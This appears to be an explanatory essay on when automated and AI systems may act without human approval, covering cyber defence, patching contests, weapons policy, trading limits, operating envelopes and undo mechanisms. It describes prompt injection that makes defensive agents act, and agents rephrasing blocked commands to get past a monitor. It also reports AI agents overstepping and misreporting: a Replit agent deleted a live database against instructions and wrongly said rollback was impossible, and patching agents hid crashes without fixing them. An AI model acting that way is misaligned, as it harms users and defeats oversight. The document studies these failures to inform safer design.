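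An attacker who knows how a defence reacts can use that reaction to cause harm. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, to stop guessing. If five wrong guesses lock an account for half an hour, an attacker with only a list of usernames can lock out all 2,000 employees of a company by making 10,000 guesses every half hour, or about six a second. The Conficker worm caused such lockouts in 2009 as a side effect of guessing passwords to spread.

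Automatic blocking has a similar weakness. A sender can put a false return address on some kinds of internet traffic, so an attacker can send a company obviously hostile traffic that seems to come from its payment provider. The defence then blocks the provider's address, and customers can no longer pay. In 2006 Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok described a subtler version, the allergy attack, against programs that learn to recognise attacks. The attacker sends malicious traffic that contains pieces of normal requests, so the program produces a filter that blocks the normal requests too.

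Language models give attackers another way to mislead automated defences. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), official guidance from five countries, warns that attackers can put instructions in an email that cause an agent monitoring the mailbox to download malicious software. Text hidden in a log or an email could similarly lead a defensive agent to conclude that a healthy finance server has an intruder on it. The agent would then take the server offline without the attacker having to break into it.

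Human approval doesn't reliably prevent disruptive shutdowns. When criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in May 2021, staff shut down the whole 5,500-mile pipeline about an hour after finding the ransom note. It stayed closed for five days, although investigators found no sign that the intruders had reached the systems that control the fuel. The shutdown may still have been reasonable, since nobody could be sure of that at the time. A network that clearly separated office computers from pipeline controls would have given staff a better option.

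Defenders can limit the damage when an attacker tricks an automatic system into isolating machines. They can list addresses and machines that no automatic rule may cut off, and require two signs of attack that an attacker would have to fake separately. They can also cap isolations at, for example, ten an hour, so that a trick can take down at most ten machines before a person looks. But at Slammer's rate, one infected machine becomes ten in about 28 seconds, so a worm that fast would exceed the cap almost at once. A separate rule, such as cutting the links between whole segments of the network, would have to handle it. Ghanem leaves changes to such limits, and the retraining of detection models, to people. An attacker who can influence the limits or the retraining weakens every decision that depends on them.

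### Writing patches in a contest

The best-known test of AI that repairs software without help is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the 2025 final, systems built by seven teams ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, searching real open-source programs, mostly for flaws the organisers had planted, and writing patches. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, patched 43, and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

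The teams patched 43 flaws, which is 68 per cent of all 63 and about 80 per cent of the 54 that their systems found. DARPA's article says in one place that they patched 68 per cent of the flaws they identified, and Ghanem repeats this, but a correction at the end of the article makes clear that the figure refers to all 63.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the cost of about $152 a task as the cost of one success of any kind, which could be a patch, an input that proves a flaw exists, a verdict on a bug report or a set of linked findings. It therefore doesn't show what a patch costs. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws they patched (43 planted and 11 real). The $6,600 figure overstates what one system would spend on a patch, because teams often patched the same flaw.

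Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the contest's records and the teams' code. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but their findings are not especially flattering to the systems. The 43 patched flaws are the total for all the systems, and none came close to running perfectly. The systems in second and third place stopped working after the third and fourth of seven phases. The winner scored almost 80 per cent more than the runner-up largely because its system kept running. A company relying on one of the systems that stopped would have had no working defence for much of the week.

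A single basic technique, such as feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until it crashes, could find around half of the planted flaws. The organisers also supplied test programs that gave the systems a way into the code. They kept the penalty for errors low to encourage experiments, so a team whose submissions were half wrong lost only about 6 per cent of its score. A company would lose far more if half the patches it installed were wrong.

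Outside the contest, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler patching agents the same flaws, along with inputs that triggered them. They automatically tested whether each patched program still built, whether the crash was gone and whether the program's functions still worked. Two reviewers then read the patches that passed and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other agent. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. One made an image program draw the wrong colours at the edges, and another created a memory leak.

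Both agents used a model from February 2025, and newer models should make fewer such mistakes. The contest systems mostly did better, with 84 per cent of the winner's patches and 79 per cent of the runner-up's judged accurate. A more basic problem is that the tests can't catch an error nobody wrote a test for. Checking the 110 patches by hand took two person-weeks. That is roughly 45 minutes per patch, about as long as the contest systems took to submit one. If AI makes patches faster than people can check them, the volume problem moves to the reviewers.

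The contest systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in programs written in Java but none of the six in C, according to CyberScoop, a news site. Operating systems and much industrial equipment rely heavily on C. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Researchers reviewed each fix before submitting it.

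An AI system can safely write a patch without asking, because a reviewer who gets a bad patch loses only the time it takes to reject it. The contest tested patch writing thoroughly, but nobody installed the patches on a live service with customers, and no attacker was trying to mislead the systems.

### Installing them everywhere at once

On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed customers' Windows computers. The update, sent at 04:09 UTC, was a file that told CrowdStrike's software how to recognise a new attack technique. The file gave the software 21 values to check, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. Earlier files had not used the twenty-first value, so the mismatch had stayed hidden. CrowdStrike's automatic checker passed the file because it was built on the wrong assumption that the software would supply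 all 21.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. Many of the machines crashed again each time they started, so they couldn't download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and customers needed days to recover.

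Customers could choose to run an older version of CrowdStrike's software until others had tested the new one. That choice did not cover files like this one, which the company sent to everyone at once to deliver defences against new attacks quickly. Few customers had knowingly given up the delay.

A person asked to approve the file CrowdStrike released in July 2024 would have seen that it had passed its checks, and would probably have agreed. Starting one ordinary computer with the file would have revealed the fault immediately. If CrowdStrike had released it to 1 per cent of machines first and waited to see the result, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Waiting is risky during an attack, though, because the other 99 per cent of machines stay exposed in the meantime. Ghanem would let an AI system install its own patch on live machines only with such a trial group, a fixed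 set of tests and automatic restoration of the old version. In the CrowdStrike case, restoration would also have had to work on a machine that couldn't start.

It was clear that CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file, and Delta Air Lines sued the company over it. Liability is less clear when a customer's AI repairs software that another company sells. Schneier, Adkins and Evron imagine networks that find and fix flaws without waiting for the vendor. They expect this to improve security, but say it raises questions about whether the patches are correct and compatible with other software, and who is liable for them. Suppose an AI system patches a hospital's records software, and the vendor's next update conflicts with the patch and corrupts some records. The vendor can say that it never approved the patch, and the AI's supplier can say that the hospital chose to install it. The essay calls its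 scenarios speculative, but before letting the AI install patches, a hospital can settle in its contracts who would be liable.

### Striking back

Attacking the intruder's computers is the hardest action to justify without approval. Blocking the traffic or isolating the affected machine usually protects the defender just as quickly, so a counterattack can wait for approval. The computer that appears to be attacking also often belongs to another victim. Hutchins describes Emotet, a criminal network that had infected 1.6 million systems by January 2021 and sent malicious emails from its victims' own accounts. A program that struck back at the senders would have attacked companies that Emotet had already infected.

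In 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency, told *Wired* that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could counterattack automatically. He objected that attackers can route their traffic through a third country, which might then receive the counterattack. The claim about MonsterMind rests on his account, but his objection applies to any program that counterattacks automatically. An attacker could provoke it into striking a target of the attacker's choice, which could do far more harm than blocking a payment provider.

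American law also forbids private companies from breaking into other people's computers, even to stop an attack. Governments have more authority but usually act slowly. Police in several countries jointly planned an operation against the Emotet malware, seized its servers in January 2021, and used them that April to remove it from victims' computers.

### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

Cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents based on large language models on 1 May 2026, according to CISA. The guidance covers agents doing any kind of work, not only network defence. The agencies recommend using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never giving them broad or unrestricted access, and widening their authority in stages.

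The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. They say an agent should not take high-impact actions without it, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

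The rule about logs follows from one of the agencies' scenarios. A company lets an agent write anywhere on its computers so that it can install patches. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it does both and erases the evidence of what the employee has been doing. Narrower permissions would have prevented this without an approval step. The agencies also describe an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and switches off security updates because they require restarts.

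The guidance is weakest on urgent decisions. The agencies advise operators to make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That is a safe default for an agent that processes invoices, but stopping may be dangerous when an intruder is spreading through a network. The agencies make no general exception for emergencies, though they recommend monitoring that can pause an agent and automatic limits on its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

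Operators can still resolve this, because they decide what counts as high-impact. A company could reasonably let a fixed rule isolate any laptop that starts to scan the network. It could also let an AI agent isolate a single laptop on subtler evidence, with the laptop reconnected automatically after an hour unless an analyst extends the isolation. It could require human approval before any person or program disconnects the main database, but it would then need an analyst on duty around the clock to give that approval.

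## Can people approve a class of actions instead of each one?

People can approve a class of actions before any specific case arises. For example, a company can approve thousands of possible isolations at once by letting a fixed rule isolate any laptop that starts scanning the network. A pre-authorised action class is a kind of action that a person has approved in advance for a machine to take whenever stated conditions hold. Protective relays have worked this way for decades. The machine's operating envelope is the set of limits on scope, size, rate and duration within which it may act without asking.

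Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent refund customers whose parcels never arrived. Its envelope might look like this.

| Part of the envelope | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Refund the card that paid for the order |
| Triggering condition | The courier's records show no delivery after 14 days |
| Limit on size | £50 a refund |
| Limit on rate | 200 refunds a day |
| Expiry | The permission lapses after 90 days unless someone renews it |
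| Fallback | Pay nothing and pass the case to staff |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |

The fallback and the owner are easy to leave out because the agent usually works without them. The fallback determines what happens when a case falls outside the approved class. The owner is responsible for the limits, and anyone who wants to change them must ask the owner.

A manager can approve one refund by judging whether it is right, but approving a whole class requires estimating how much could be lost before anyone notices a fault. If each action can do harm *s*, the machine can take *r* actions a day, and a person takes *t* days to notice a fault, the loss can reach *s* × *r* × *t*. The shop could lose £10,000 a day, so it could lose £70,000 if staff check the accounts weekly. Checking them daily would reduce the possible loss as much as cutting the maximum refund to about £7.

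### Choosing what a machine may do alone

Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much freedom a machine should have over an action:

- consequence, meaning how severe the harm is if the action is wrong;
- reversibility, meaning whether people can undo it and how quickly;
- time-criticality, which compares the time available with the time a competent reviewer needs;
- verifiability, meaning whether a check that is independent of the acting model can confirm that the action is right;
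- adversarial exposure, meaning whether an opponent can influence the information behind the action.

Reversibility matters most in this scheme because a mistake that people can undo does no lasting damage. A machine may act entirely alone only if the action rates well on reversibility, consequence, verifiability and exposure, as sorting security alerts does. It may act within an envelope, with a person watching, if there is no time for review and the action is either reversible or verifiable. A person approves each action that is harmful or hard to undo, if there is time. If nobody can check the machine's judgement and the stakes or the exposure are high, the machine only advises. The machine may not take an action that is outside the envelope and can't wait for approval, so the organisation accepts any harm that results from not acting.

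These rules can conflict. Suppose a model suspects, on subtle evidence, that an intruder controls a company's main server. One rule lets the model isolate the server, because staff can reconnect it later and there is no time for review. Another lets the model only advise, because nobody can independently check the suspicion and the intruder may have planted the evidence. Ghanem presents each level as a maximum, which suggests that the stricter rule applies and the server stays connected until a person decides.

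Ghanem also describes the actions inside an envelope as reversible, but the rule allows irreversible ones if an independent check can confirm them. This matters for weapons. A shot can't be undone, so the case for letting a ship's gun fire without approval for each shot depends on how well something other than the firing software can confirm that the target is a missile.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

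Written limits on a system also have to be enforced. One way to do this is runtime assurance, which means monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a safer one before it does harm. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller does the normal work, although engineers can't prove that it always behaves safely, perhaps because it learned its behaviour from data. A simple controller that they can prove safe, and that might only brake, stands by to take over. A monitor, which must also be simple enough to verify, decides which controller is in charge.

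The monitor must act before the danger is obvious, because by then the simple controller may be unable to help. So engineers work out the recovery region, which contains every state from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the complex controller could take the system out of this region before the next check. If it could, the monitor switches to the simple controller immediately.

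For a car with an obstacle ahead, the recovery region depends on the stopping distance. At speed *v*, with braking rate *a* and a delay *τ* before the brakes come on, the car needs

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/2*a*.

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If an automatic monitor takes 0.1 seconds to take over, the vehicle travels another 2 metres before braking, so the monitor must act when the obstacle is 42 metres away. A person who takes two seconds to respond adds 40 metres, so they must get the warning at 80 metres.

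That assumes the car holds its speed during the delay. If the complex controller is wrongly accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 43 metres to stop with the automatic takeover and about 114 with the person, because it reaches 26 metres a second before the person brakes. The delay also lowers the car's safe speed. If its sensors reach 60 metres ahead, it can safely travel at 24 metres a second with the automatic takeover but only about 16.5 if it relies on the person. Designers can therefore give a complex controller much more freedom when the fallback is quick.

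The US Air Force has used the same idea on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. Software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the ground. If only a last-moment recovery can prevent a crash, the software rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

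The proof covers only the conditions the engineers assumed. On ice, the same car might brake at 2 metres per second squared. The automatic takeover would then need 102 metres instead of 42, so a monitor set for a dry road would switch 60 metres too late. Braking is also a poor fallback when a lorry is close behind.

Software agents have no equivalent of the braking formula. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a "behavioral envelope" for applications that AI agents run. Developers write a specification that lists the agents, tools, data sources and points where a person must agree, along with what each part may do. A separate layer of software checks the interactions between the parts, so that safety doesn't depend on an agent's own restraint, and another component controls how far agents may change the application's structure. A prototype shows that developers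 can build some of these mechanisms, but not how much harm they prevent. The design can refuse an action or pause for a person, but it has no proven controller that can bring a half-finished task back to a safe state.

### Weapons that may fire without asking

American policy already allows autonomous weapons to be approved by class. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service.

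The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that an operator supervises them and they select equipment as targets, not people. Such attacks can leave too little time, or involve too many targets, for a person to approve each response.

Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and trained operators. Like other autonomous weapons, they must complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator. A weapon approved by the senior review needs a new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures change substantially.

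The directive requires that operators be able to stop a supervised weapon before it does unacceptable damage. Against a supersonic missile, that can only mean stopping a gun that keeps firing at the wrong things. The exemption's wording would not have protected the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, because the military counts a crewed aircraft as equipment. To protect it, commanders would have had to set narrower limits for the Patriot, such as corridors where it must not fire.

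The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, so it sets no limits on a program that automatically strikes back at an intruder's computers. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 version for keeping such waivers and concluded that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the president issued the memorandum on 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. In late July, the law and policy site Just Security described the update as pending and argued that the definitions needed tightening because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with supervised ones.

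Governments have not settled how broad a class of actions one approval may cover. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no significant military operation should rest on an AI's decision alone. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, points out that Bessent did not explain whether a commander could approve a whole operation or must confirm every strike. China's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. If one approval can cover an operation with hundreds of strikes, the agreement may change very little.

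Someone also has to check that a weapon stays within its limits once it is in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of ten officials, each responsible for a military AI project. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so the survey doesn't show how common the problem is.

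### Limits on automated trading

Since 2011, the American market access rule has required stockbrokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset financial limit, that look wrong in price or size, or that seem to be duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

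Knight Capital, one of the largest American share traders, was subject to this rule on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new trading software on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a now-abandoned function, so the eighth server started running that function. It split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, but it no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more.

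In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million and never recovered as an independent company.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where these positions built up, but the limit was not connected to the system that sent the orders. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. Staff were relying on a screen that showed positions but raised no automatic alarm. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then started running the old function too. A limit connected to the order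 system would have given them time to find the cause before changing anything.

Each of Knight's orders could look reasonable, so a check on single orders would not necessarily have stopped them. European Union rules that took effect in 2018 require trading firms to cap how many times a strategy may run automatically. A system that reaches the cap must switch itself off until a designated member of staff switches it on again. Firms must also limit the price, value and volume of orders, be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and have a named person authorise each new algorithm before use. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. The rules leave most of the numbers to firms, so a firm that sets its cap at ten million could comply and still repeat much of Knight's loss.

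### A limit on each step but not on the total

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching too high. If the pilots corrected the movement with the switches on their control columns, the software waited five seconds and, if the sensor still showed a high angle, moved the tail again. Boeing had limited each movement to 2.5 degrees but had not limited the number of movements. Two uncorrected activations were enough to move the tail to about the end of its range.

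MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the airflow. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 20 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew repeatedly countered it, but the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar fault, killing 157.

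Pilots could switch off the motor that moved the tail, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals, and the Lion Air crew never switched the motor off. The Ethiopian crew did, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back with the hand wheel. In Sha's terms, MCAS had taken the aircraft out of the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback could work.

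Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and stops if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle rises too far, and it can't move the tail further than pilots can counter by pulling back on the column. The first change makes the trigger more reliable, and the other two limit the damage if it's wrong.

### Acting on predicted approval

An envelope has to describe acceptable actions in advance, which is hard to do for an assistant that might do almost anything. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents, which don't need such a description. The agent predicts how highly a particular person would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating without waiting for the person's approval. The agent doesn't pursue a goal of its own, so it has no reason to resist correction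 unless it predicts that the person would approve of resisting.

Arbital's version asks a person about a small random share of actions, which also provides new ratings to learn from. But predicted ratings are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which are often the ones where a careful person would want to be asked.

An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted rating tends to pick one it has overrated. Suppose it considers 1,000 actions that the person would rate equally, and its prediction errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. The action it picks will seem about 32 points better than it is, because it is the one the agent overrated most. The overestimate grows as the agent considers more actions.

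The ratings may also be poor guides. Christiano's proposal relies on the judgment a person would reach after long consideration, but the easiest data to collect are quick clicks from people who approve almost everything. An agent that predicted those clicks perfectly would copy those people's mistakes. Approving an action in theory also doesn't give an agent permission to take it. In Yan's experiment, 88 per cent of participants approved an assistant's unrequested call to the airport, but an agent that acted on the typical answer would override the other 12 per cent every time.

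A machine reviewer uses the same kind of prediction more cautiously, to veto actions that another system proposes. One example is the classifier that stopped 89 per cent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. But an agent that can keep rephrasing a blocked command gets more chances to have it approved. If each attempt independently had an 11 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is about 30 per cent in three attempts and 69 per cent in ten. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower, but a limit on blocked attempts is still an important part of the envelope.

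A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may also overlook the same things. Ghanem measures this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes planted by someone else. Suppose 2 per cent of an agent's actions are dangerous mistakes and the reviewer misses 10 per cent of planted ones. If the ratio is one, 0.2 per cent of actions are dangerous and get through. If the ratio is four, the reviewer misses 40 per cent of the agent's own mistakes, so 0.8 per cent get through. Testing the reviewer only on planted mistakes can't reveal this difference.

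### Permitted steps, forbidden results

The most serious objection to envelopes is that harmless steps can combine into a harmful result. The shop's agent is not allowed to refund more than £50 at a time, but it could settle a £400 claim with eight refunds of £50. An agent allowed to read customer records and email suppliers can send the records to a supplier. Nobody can check every combination beforehand, because even 20 permitted actions allow 3.2 million sequences of five.

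Designers can limit results as well as individual steps. The shop could cap the total that any customer receives in a month, and it could bar the agent from emailing outsiders once it has read a customer's record. These rules need software that tracks the whole task, which is why Luo and Leon-Garcia set permissions for the whole application instead of for each agent. But such rules only block combinations of steps that someone thought to forbid.

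Weapons raise the same difficulty. One program may find targets, another rank them and a third assign them to launchers, and none is an autonomous weapon by itself. CSIS favours treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Reviewers would then have to assess what the combined software can do, including how much time it leaves the person who gives the order.

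A list of permitted actions stops the machine from taking a new kind of action, but it gives little protection in an unforeseen situation that still meets the usual condition for acting. If the courier's database fails and shows every parcel as undelivered, the condition that the owner approved for refunds will appear to be met. The agent will pay 200 mistaken refunds that day before it reaches the daily cap, which limits the loss to £10,000 even though nobody foresaw the cause. But the cap also applies in a real emergency. If a warehouse burns down with 2,000 parcels inside, the last customers wait ten days for their money unless a person steps in.

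### Limits that widen

Limits also tend to loosen after they have worked well for a while. Boeing first allowed MCAS to move the tail by 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more help at low speed. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that key engineers at the aviation regulator had not known of the change, so they had been assessing a much weaker system.

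An agent's clean record under one limit is weaker evidence of how it will perform under a higher one. If the agent makes 1,000 refunds without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent, provided that future refunds resemble past ones. Raising the limit from £50 to £500 breaks that condition, because expensive goods attract different customers and more fraud.

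Exceptions can also widen an envelope without changing its text. The US Department of Homeland Security has revised its AI policy so that the chief AI officer, who oversees the policy's limits, can also waive any requirement, including bans on particular uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult other officials and document the reasons, and can't waive the law or government-wide policy.

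Officials sometimes widen approvals deliberately, and they may be right to do so. In a September 2026 memo, Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, told the military to bring anti-drone systems into service faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system, and told officials to rely on clearances that another service has already granted. Officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation, which may make refusing feel riskier than agreeing. The memo also provides for approvals that expire, and it does not change the rules on when troops may use the systems. Reusing a clearance saves time if the conditions match, but a jammer that one service tested in a desert may cause trouble near an airport.

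Ghanem wants a record of who approved each widening of an envelope. A record helps investigators later, but it doesn't stop a series of small increases that each look reasonable. If the shop's owner raised the £50 refund limit by 10 per cent every time the 90-day permission came up for renewal, the limit would reach about £230 in four years. Resetting it to £50 whenever the permission lapses could prevent this, because the owner would then have to justify the whole £230, not just the latest 10 per cent.

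## Can people review fast actions afterwards and undo them?

An operating envelope limits the harm a machine can do before anyone notices, and being able to undo its actions reduces how much of that harm lasts. The online shop's agent could pay out £10,000 a day in mistaken refunds. If the payment company lets the shop cancel a refund within three days, staff who check the accounts every second day can recover nearly all of that money. They no longer have to decide within the time budget, and they review refunds the agent has made instead of ones it proposes.

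Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed this arrangement for AI agents and called it post-facto validation. They argue that people find it much easier to judge a program's result than to predict what it will do by reading it, though the process may matter more in some cases, such as an audit report. Their design lets users undo actions where possible and otherwise narrows the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read email but not send any. They built a prototype but published no test results, so the evidence comes from later systems.

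### Four ways to keep an action reversible

Rollback restores a system from a snapshot, which is a saved copy of its earlier state. This reverses every change made since the snapshot, including changes nobody foresaw, but it only works on systems the owner controls. A company can roll back its own database but not a customer's inbox. The agent's record of its work also has to match the restored system, or the agent will act on changes that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the system and the record together and keeps notes on the failed attempt.

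A compensating transaction is a second action that cancels the first, as a refund cancels a payment. It can work on other people's systems, but someone has to write the cancelling action, and it often doesn't undo everything. For example, a cancellation fee may remain. If nobody has written a cancelling action, Patil and colleagues have a language model propose one and test both actions on a small copy of the data. Cancelling actions are easy to get wrong. For example, software meant to undo sending a message may delete the wrong message.

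Staged release limits how many people a mistake affects by sending a change to a small group first. A 1 per cent trial would have reduced the number of people affected by CrowdStrike's faulty file in 2024. The group must be large enough to reveal the fault. If a change crashes one machine in 1,000, a trial on 100 machines has about a 10 per cent chance of showing it, and a trial on 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance.

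The last technique is to hold an effect back until a person or an automatic check releases it. The "undo send" button in email programs works this way, delaying a message for a few seconds so the sender can stop it instead of having to recall it. Holding back protects people better than the other three techniques, but it is useless when an action has to be fast to work, as with braking a train.

### Tests of undo for AI agents

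*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these techniques. When an agent books a holiday, for example, it reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, and the software cancels them in reverse order if a later step fails. The confirmation email can't be recalled, so the software holds it until every other step has succeeded. In a test, it stopped all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

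The same software also helped when calls to other programs failed. With a 30 per cent chance of a fault in each call, agents using it finished 57 per cent of 30 customer-service tasks without leaving stray effects, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for six other methods. A simpler method that restores a checkpoint and replays the agent's steps did about as well, at 53 per cent, but restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email. The software's perfect score on emails depends on a developer having labelled email as irreversible. It would send a wrongly labelled message immediately.

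YoloFS, the file system described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, keeps all of an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept them itself. It also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and they interrupted users less.

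In *STRATUS*, AI agents respond to cloud computing failures by trying a repair, undoing it if it doesn't help and then trying another. Its developers report that it solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents, measured on benchmarks rather than live services.

Agents that can do a task often can't recover when it goes wrong. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) simulated a common fault in which an agent's request succeeds but the confirmation never arrives. An agent that has paid a bill can't tell whether the payment went through, and if it pays again, it may charge the customer twice. Two small models completed 83.5 per cent of the tasks when the fault was absent, but in those same tasks they recovered from the fault only 46.7 per cent of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an effect in 53 per cent of trials. Two stronger commercial models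 recovered only 21 per cent of the time when they simply tried again.

The most effective remedy was for the server to recognise repeated requests and ignore them, so that the agent could safely try again. With this protection on all 12 test tasks, the commercial models recovered 97 per cent of the time and duplicated nothing. But when a fault occurred halfway through a change with several steps, three of the four recovery methods never worked, and the fourth worked about a quarter of the time. The tests were simulations with one fault at a time, but they still matter for undoing actions, because a refund is also a request and can get lost or be sent twice.

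### Finding the mistake in time

The undo window is the period during which people can still reverse an action at a tolerable cost. Let *D* be the time they take to discover the mistake, *R* the time they take to reverse it and *U* the undo window. Undo works only if

*D* + *R* ≤ *U*.

Suppose a company keeps a copy of its database from each of the last seven nights. An agent corrupts some records, and staff notice ten days later, when every copy contains the corruption. If the company also kept monthly copies, it could recover the old records, though it would have to re-enter any changes customers had made since then.

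Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that mentioned whether the user noticed the harm, most users noticed immediately, but 10 per cent noticed later and 8 per cent never did. Users could not rely on the agents to report the harm, since in 68 per cent of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the harm was permanent and 31 per cent was easy to repair. People are more likely to publish a disaster than a near miss, so the true share of permanent harm is probably lower.

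In the best-known case, in July 2025, the American software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin found the mistake quickly and could undo it, but he would have lost the data if he had believed the agent.

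Rollback can also fail because nobody has tested it. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted the company's live database by mistake. None of its five backup methods worked properly, so staff restored a copy that the same engineer happened to have made six hours earlier. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing rollback procedures and, before switching an agent on, identifying the effects that nobody can reverse.

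The false missile alert in Hawaii failed on *R*. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, during a drill, an employee of the state's emergency agency sent phones across the islands a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. The recorded message for the drill had included the words "this is not a drill", and the employee later said he had believed it. He confirmed the alert when the software prompted him.

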